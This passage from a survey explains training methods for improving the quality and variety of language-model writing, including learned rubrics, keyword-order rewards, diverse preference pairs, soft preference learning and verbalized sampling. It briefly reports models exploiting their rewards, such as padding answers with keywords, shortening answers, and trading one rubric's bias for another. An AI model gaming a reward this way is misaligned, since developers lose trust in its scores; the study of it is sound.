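3. Show another model the cases in which the AI version scored too high, and ask it to revise the instructions for reasons of real quality, not superficial signs of authorship.
4. Repeat, and keep the instructions that put the experts furthest ahead.
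5. Train the writer on the resulting rubrics, then look for new weaknesses in its text and start again.

A trial with 52 sections from 13 papers used new rubrics that rewarded choosing what to include and sticking to the section's purpose. With these rubrics, the experts' average score on papers held back for testing went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.8 points above it.

One result suggests that a rubric learned this way detects more than human authorship. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers but only 0.37 for badly written ones, although people wrote both.

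Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B to write paper sections, continue stories from old novels and write sections of Wikipedia articles. GPT-5.6 marked the results on a scale where the human original scores 10. For papers, the table gives the lowest score from three successive sets of rubrics.

| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
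| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

These scores favor the trained model because its training used rubrics of the same kind. The third set of paper rubrics is a fairer test, since the researchers did not use it in training. On that set, the model's score rose from 8.4 to 9.6, which only equals Claude Opus 5.5's score. The researchers suggest that the Wikipedia gain was small partly because the judge used in training was too weak.

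There is little evidence from human readers. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model's versions of sections from their own papers to the original Qwen model's by 16 to 2, and its stories by 19 to 1. Chance is unlikely to explain these margins, but the researchers had designed the method and may prefer the kind of writing it rewards. They also did not compare the trained model with human authors or stronger models. Jason Weston, one of the researchers, nevertheless announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", according to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026).

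Training also created new faults. After the first round on papers, the model's score on the first set of rubrics rose to 11.0, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0, much as correcting a reward can replace one bias with another. A second round of training fixed the drop. In stories, the average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the human authors averaged 17. Adding a small program that rewards human-like sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2.

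The method needs no new human ratings, but it needs plenty of expert writing and a strong judge. Qwen3.5-27B, used as a judge, ranked AI stories above human ones even with the learned rubrics. The study also didn't measure whether the trained model's stories were varied, and a model could learn one excellent way to continue a story and use it every time.

### Turning open-ended tasks into checkable ones

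Another approach is to give the model a related task that has an answer key. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) turns preference pairs into questions. The model sees a prompt and two answers in random order, reasons about them, and says which is better. A program gives it 1 point if its choice matches the preference data and 0 if not.

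The model practises judging to improve its writing. When the researchers trained on these questions alone, the model's answers became very short, so they still used a reward model for some ordinary training, at a tenth of the weight.

On seven benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 40.8 after this training, compared with 37.5 after ordinary RLHF with the same number of examples and amount of compute. Almost half of that gain came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. DPO on the same preference pairs reached only 33.8, so the pairs alone don't explain the improvement. A model that doesn't write out its reasoning scored only 0.5 points higher than it did after RLHF, which suggests the questions mainly improve how a model thinks about a request before it answers.

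The answer key still consists of preferences, so the model also earns points for agreeing with the raters' biases.

Reference answers can also supply something to check. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o mini list the key points of three good answers to each prompt and pick out short keywords for each point. During training, a program compares the order of the keywords in the model's answer with their order in the reference. The content reward for each point is

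length of the longest shared sequence / length of the longer keyword list.

Suppose the reference keywords are *bear, beach, seal, home*. A story that mentions *seal, bear, beach, home* shares the sequence *bear, beach, home* with the reference, so it scores 3/4. A story that goes through all four reference keywords twice has eight keywords, but only four count as shared, so it scores 4/8. Other small programs check style, including length and formatting, and the final reward is the average of the content and style scores.

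Dividing by the longer list discourages padding. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of keywords that appeared anywhere in the answer, the model wrote very long answers to include them all. Its average on five benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below its average with no content reward.

A three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.1 when trained with the full method, 28.8 with a strong reward model, and 28.3 with a judge with a checklist. Preparing the data cost about $21, and the checks added 0.7% to training time, compared with 8.3% for the reward model.

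It also combined well with mathematics training. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems gave average scores of 51.9 on mathematics tests and 22.6 on open-ended ones. Replacing half the problems with open-ended prompts raised the open-ended average to 30.7 and left the mathematics average at 51.9. This is easy to try for a developer whose model has become good at mathematics but poor at conversation.

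The method is less suitable for fiction. If the reference stories are all about a lonely seal, a good story about a dishonest seal will lack many of the keywords. After training with this method, five answers to the same prompt overlapped in wording about as much as after training with a reward model, but shared wording is a weak measure of how similar their plots are.

### Choosing varied preference pairs

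None of these rewards directly encourages variety. Diverse Preference Optimization does so by changing which answers DPO learns from. Lanchantin and colleagues sample many answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would then contrast the best answer with the worst. Their method instead uses the most unusual answer from a high-scoring group as the preferred example and the most common answer from a low-scoring group as the rejected one.

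The setting ρ determines the size of the groups. Suppose the scores of a set of stories run from 2 to 10. With ρ at 25%, the high group contains every story that scores at least 8. If three of these are about a lonely seal and one, with a score of 8.3, is about a seal who lies, the method selects the story about the lying seal as the preferred one. DPO would select the highest-scoring story about the lonely seal.

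In the test where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people, the share of names, birthplaces and jobs that were unique averaged 24% before training. It fell to 9% with online DPO and rose to 54% with the new method. The paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference between the two methods in percentage points, so the share was about six times as high with the new method as with online DPO.

Gains on stories were smaller. When the model listed five keywords for a story title, the new method with ρ at 30% gave 74.6% more unique words than DPO but a 6.4% lower quality score. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the word "witness" appeared in 11 of 16 lists from the DPO model but in only one from the model trained with the new method. Unusual keywords evidently don't guarantee very different stories. When the original Llama model turned the lists into full paragraphs, those from the new method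 led to only 15% more unique words than DPO's, with quality 2% lower.

The training is ordinary DPO, but the keyword experiment needed 100 sampled answers for each of 5,000 prompts. An answer may be rare because it is bad, so the method also depends heavily on the reward model. If the reward model gives a confused story a high score, the method is especially likely to choose it. No people judged the stories.

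### Separating variety from the reference model

The KL penalty's two jobs, preserving variety and keeping the model close to its reference, get separate weights in a method from Slocum and colleagues. Soft Preference Learning maximises

E[r(x, y)] + α · H(π) − β · H(π, π_ref),

where H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers and H(π, π_ref) is their cross-entropy with the reference model. The exact solution is

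π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(β/α) · exp(r(x, y) / α).

When α equals β, this is the ordinary RLHF solution. Raising α weakens the effect of small reward gaps. Suppose 60% of raters prefer story A to story B, the reference model writes both equally often, and β is 0.1.

| α | How often the model writes A |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary RLHF or DPO) | 98.3% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 1 | 60% |

At α = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. But the reference model helps keep the text readable, and the exponent β/α weakens its influence as α rises. Suppose the reference model writes a fluent story a million times as often as a garbled one. At α = 0.2 this ratio shrinks to 1,000 to 1, and at α = 1 to only 4 to 1, so keeping out garbled text would depend almost entirely on the reward. Slocum and colleagues found that moderate values of α worked best.

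Users can get more variety by raising the sampling temperature, but this flattens the probabilities for each token separately, and one bad token can spoil the rest of a story. Soft Preference Learning flattens the probabilities of whole answers while keeping their order. In one example, DPO at a temperature of 1.4 broke down into fragments of code halfway through a story about a doctor. Soft Preference Learning, with α set to twice β, gave the doctors more varied names and relatives and mostly stayed readable.

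Slocum and colleagues compared the methods on a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, using three measures of quality and three of variety. Their method gave a better trade-off between quality and variety than changing the temperature for all nine pairs of measures. For six pairs, it also beat more careful ways of sampling. Training takes about as much compute as DPO, but a developer has to train again to change α, whereas a user can change the temperature at any time. The method also loses some accuracy on a single attempt.

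### Setting the mix of viewpoints

Raising a model's entropy doesn't ensure that its answers include any particular viewpoint. Stance-distribution matching, from Dierking and colleagues, lets the developer specify how often each viewpoint should appear when a prompt doesn't ask for one. Training then maximises the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model's mix of viewpoints close to that target.

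Suppose ordinary RLHF produces a tightly scheduled holiday plan 95% of the time and a flexible one 5% of the time, and the developer wants an even split. To match the target exactly, the model would multiply the probability of every scheduled plan by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and that of every flexible plan by 0.5/0.05, or 10. The best flexible plan would remain the most likely flexible plan, because all flexible plans get the same multiplier. Dierking and colleagues prove that the solution to their objective has this form, so it changes the balance between viewpoints but not the ranking within each.

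The method uses a judge model to decide which viewpoint each answer expresses, and adjusts the model being trained with updates similar to PPO's. In the researchers' experiments, it increased the reward on one cultural dimension while moving the mix of viewpoints on another closer to its target.

The developer has to decide which prompts need a mix and what the mix should be. An even split makes sense for holiday plans but not for whether vaccines cause autism. If the judge mislabels a flexible plan as scheduled, that would also distort the mix. Because the target concerns only the model's default, meeting it doesn't restore lost steerability.

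### Training on human writing

Human writing can provide a target for variety as well as quality. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026) found some models more varied than people and proposes fine-tuning to correct both too little and too much variety. This is an advantage over methods that always reward unusual answers, which would push an overly varied model further from human writing.

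Fine-tuning also helps test whether a model's flat prose comes from its training or from a lack of ability. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI models with trained writers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025) and *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). The models and the writers produced passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers chose the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts chose the AI passage 62% of the time.

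This is strong evidence that flat prose isn't a fixed limit of the model. A fairly small amount of extra training changed the experts' preference, at a median cost of $81 per author including the writing itself. Much of the improvement seems to have come from removing clichés and other habits typical of AI text. But the model also learned from new material in the books, so the experiment doesn't prove that it could already write this well before post-training. A convincing 450-word passage also doesn't show that a model can plan a novel or develop its own style.

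Training a model on one author risks a different kind of narrowing, in which the model writes everything in that author's voice. A developer who wants variety needs books by many authors and permission to use them.

### Asking for several answers at once

A developer who can't retrain the model can still change the prompt. Zhang, Yu and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. The developer asks the model for several answers and their probabilities in one response. A model asked for one bear story tends to return the most typical one, but asking for five, each with the probability that the model would write it, encourages it to describe a range of stories. In the researchers' creative writing tests, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking directly.

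If each user needs only one story, ordinary software should pick one of the five at random. Models are poor at choosing at random, and thirty teachers who all read the first story on the list might still get the same one. Writing five stories to use one also costs about five times as much. The method can only bring out stories the model can still write, so it won't repair bad prose.

### Matching the method to the loss

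These studies used different models and tests, so their gains can't be ranked. The choice of method depends more on which loss the developer has measured than on the reported gains.

| Loss | What to try first | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests get similar stories | Verbalized sampling, then varied preference pairs | Whether readers like the unusual stories |
| Hard problems get too few different attempts | A separate weight for entropy | Accuracy on a single attempt |
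| Prose is flat or full of clichés | Fine-tuning on good human writing, then expert-aligned rubrics | Sentence length, and variety across stories |
| Advice leaves out important points | Rubric rewards with a length limit | Whether readers can find the main point |
| Conversation is poor after mathematics training | Mixing in prompts with reference-based rewards | Mathematics scores |
| One viewpoint dominates by default | Stance-distribution matching | Whether the model still follows requests for either view |
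| The model ignores requests for another view | Training it to recognise both views | Its default answers |

If both quality and variety have fallen, it makes sense to fix the reward first, because the methods that add variety rely on it to distinguish good unusual stories from bad ones. If the judge scores miniature papers above an expert's introduction, these methods will mostly produce more varied bad writing.
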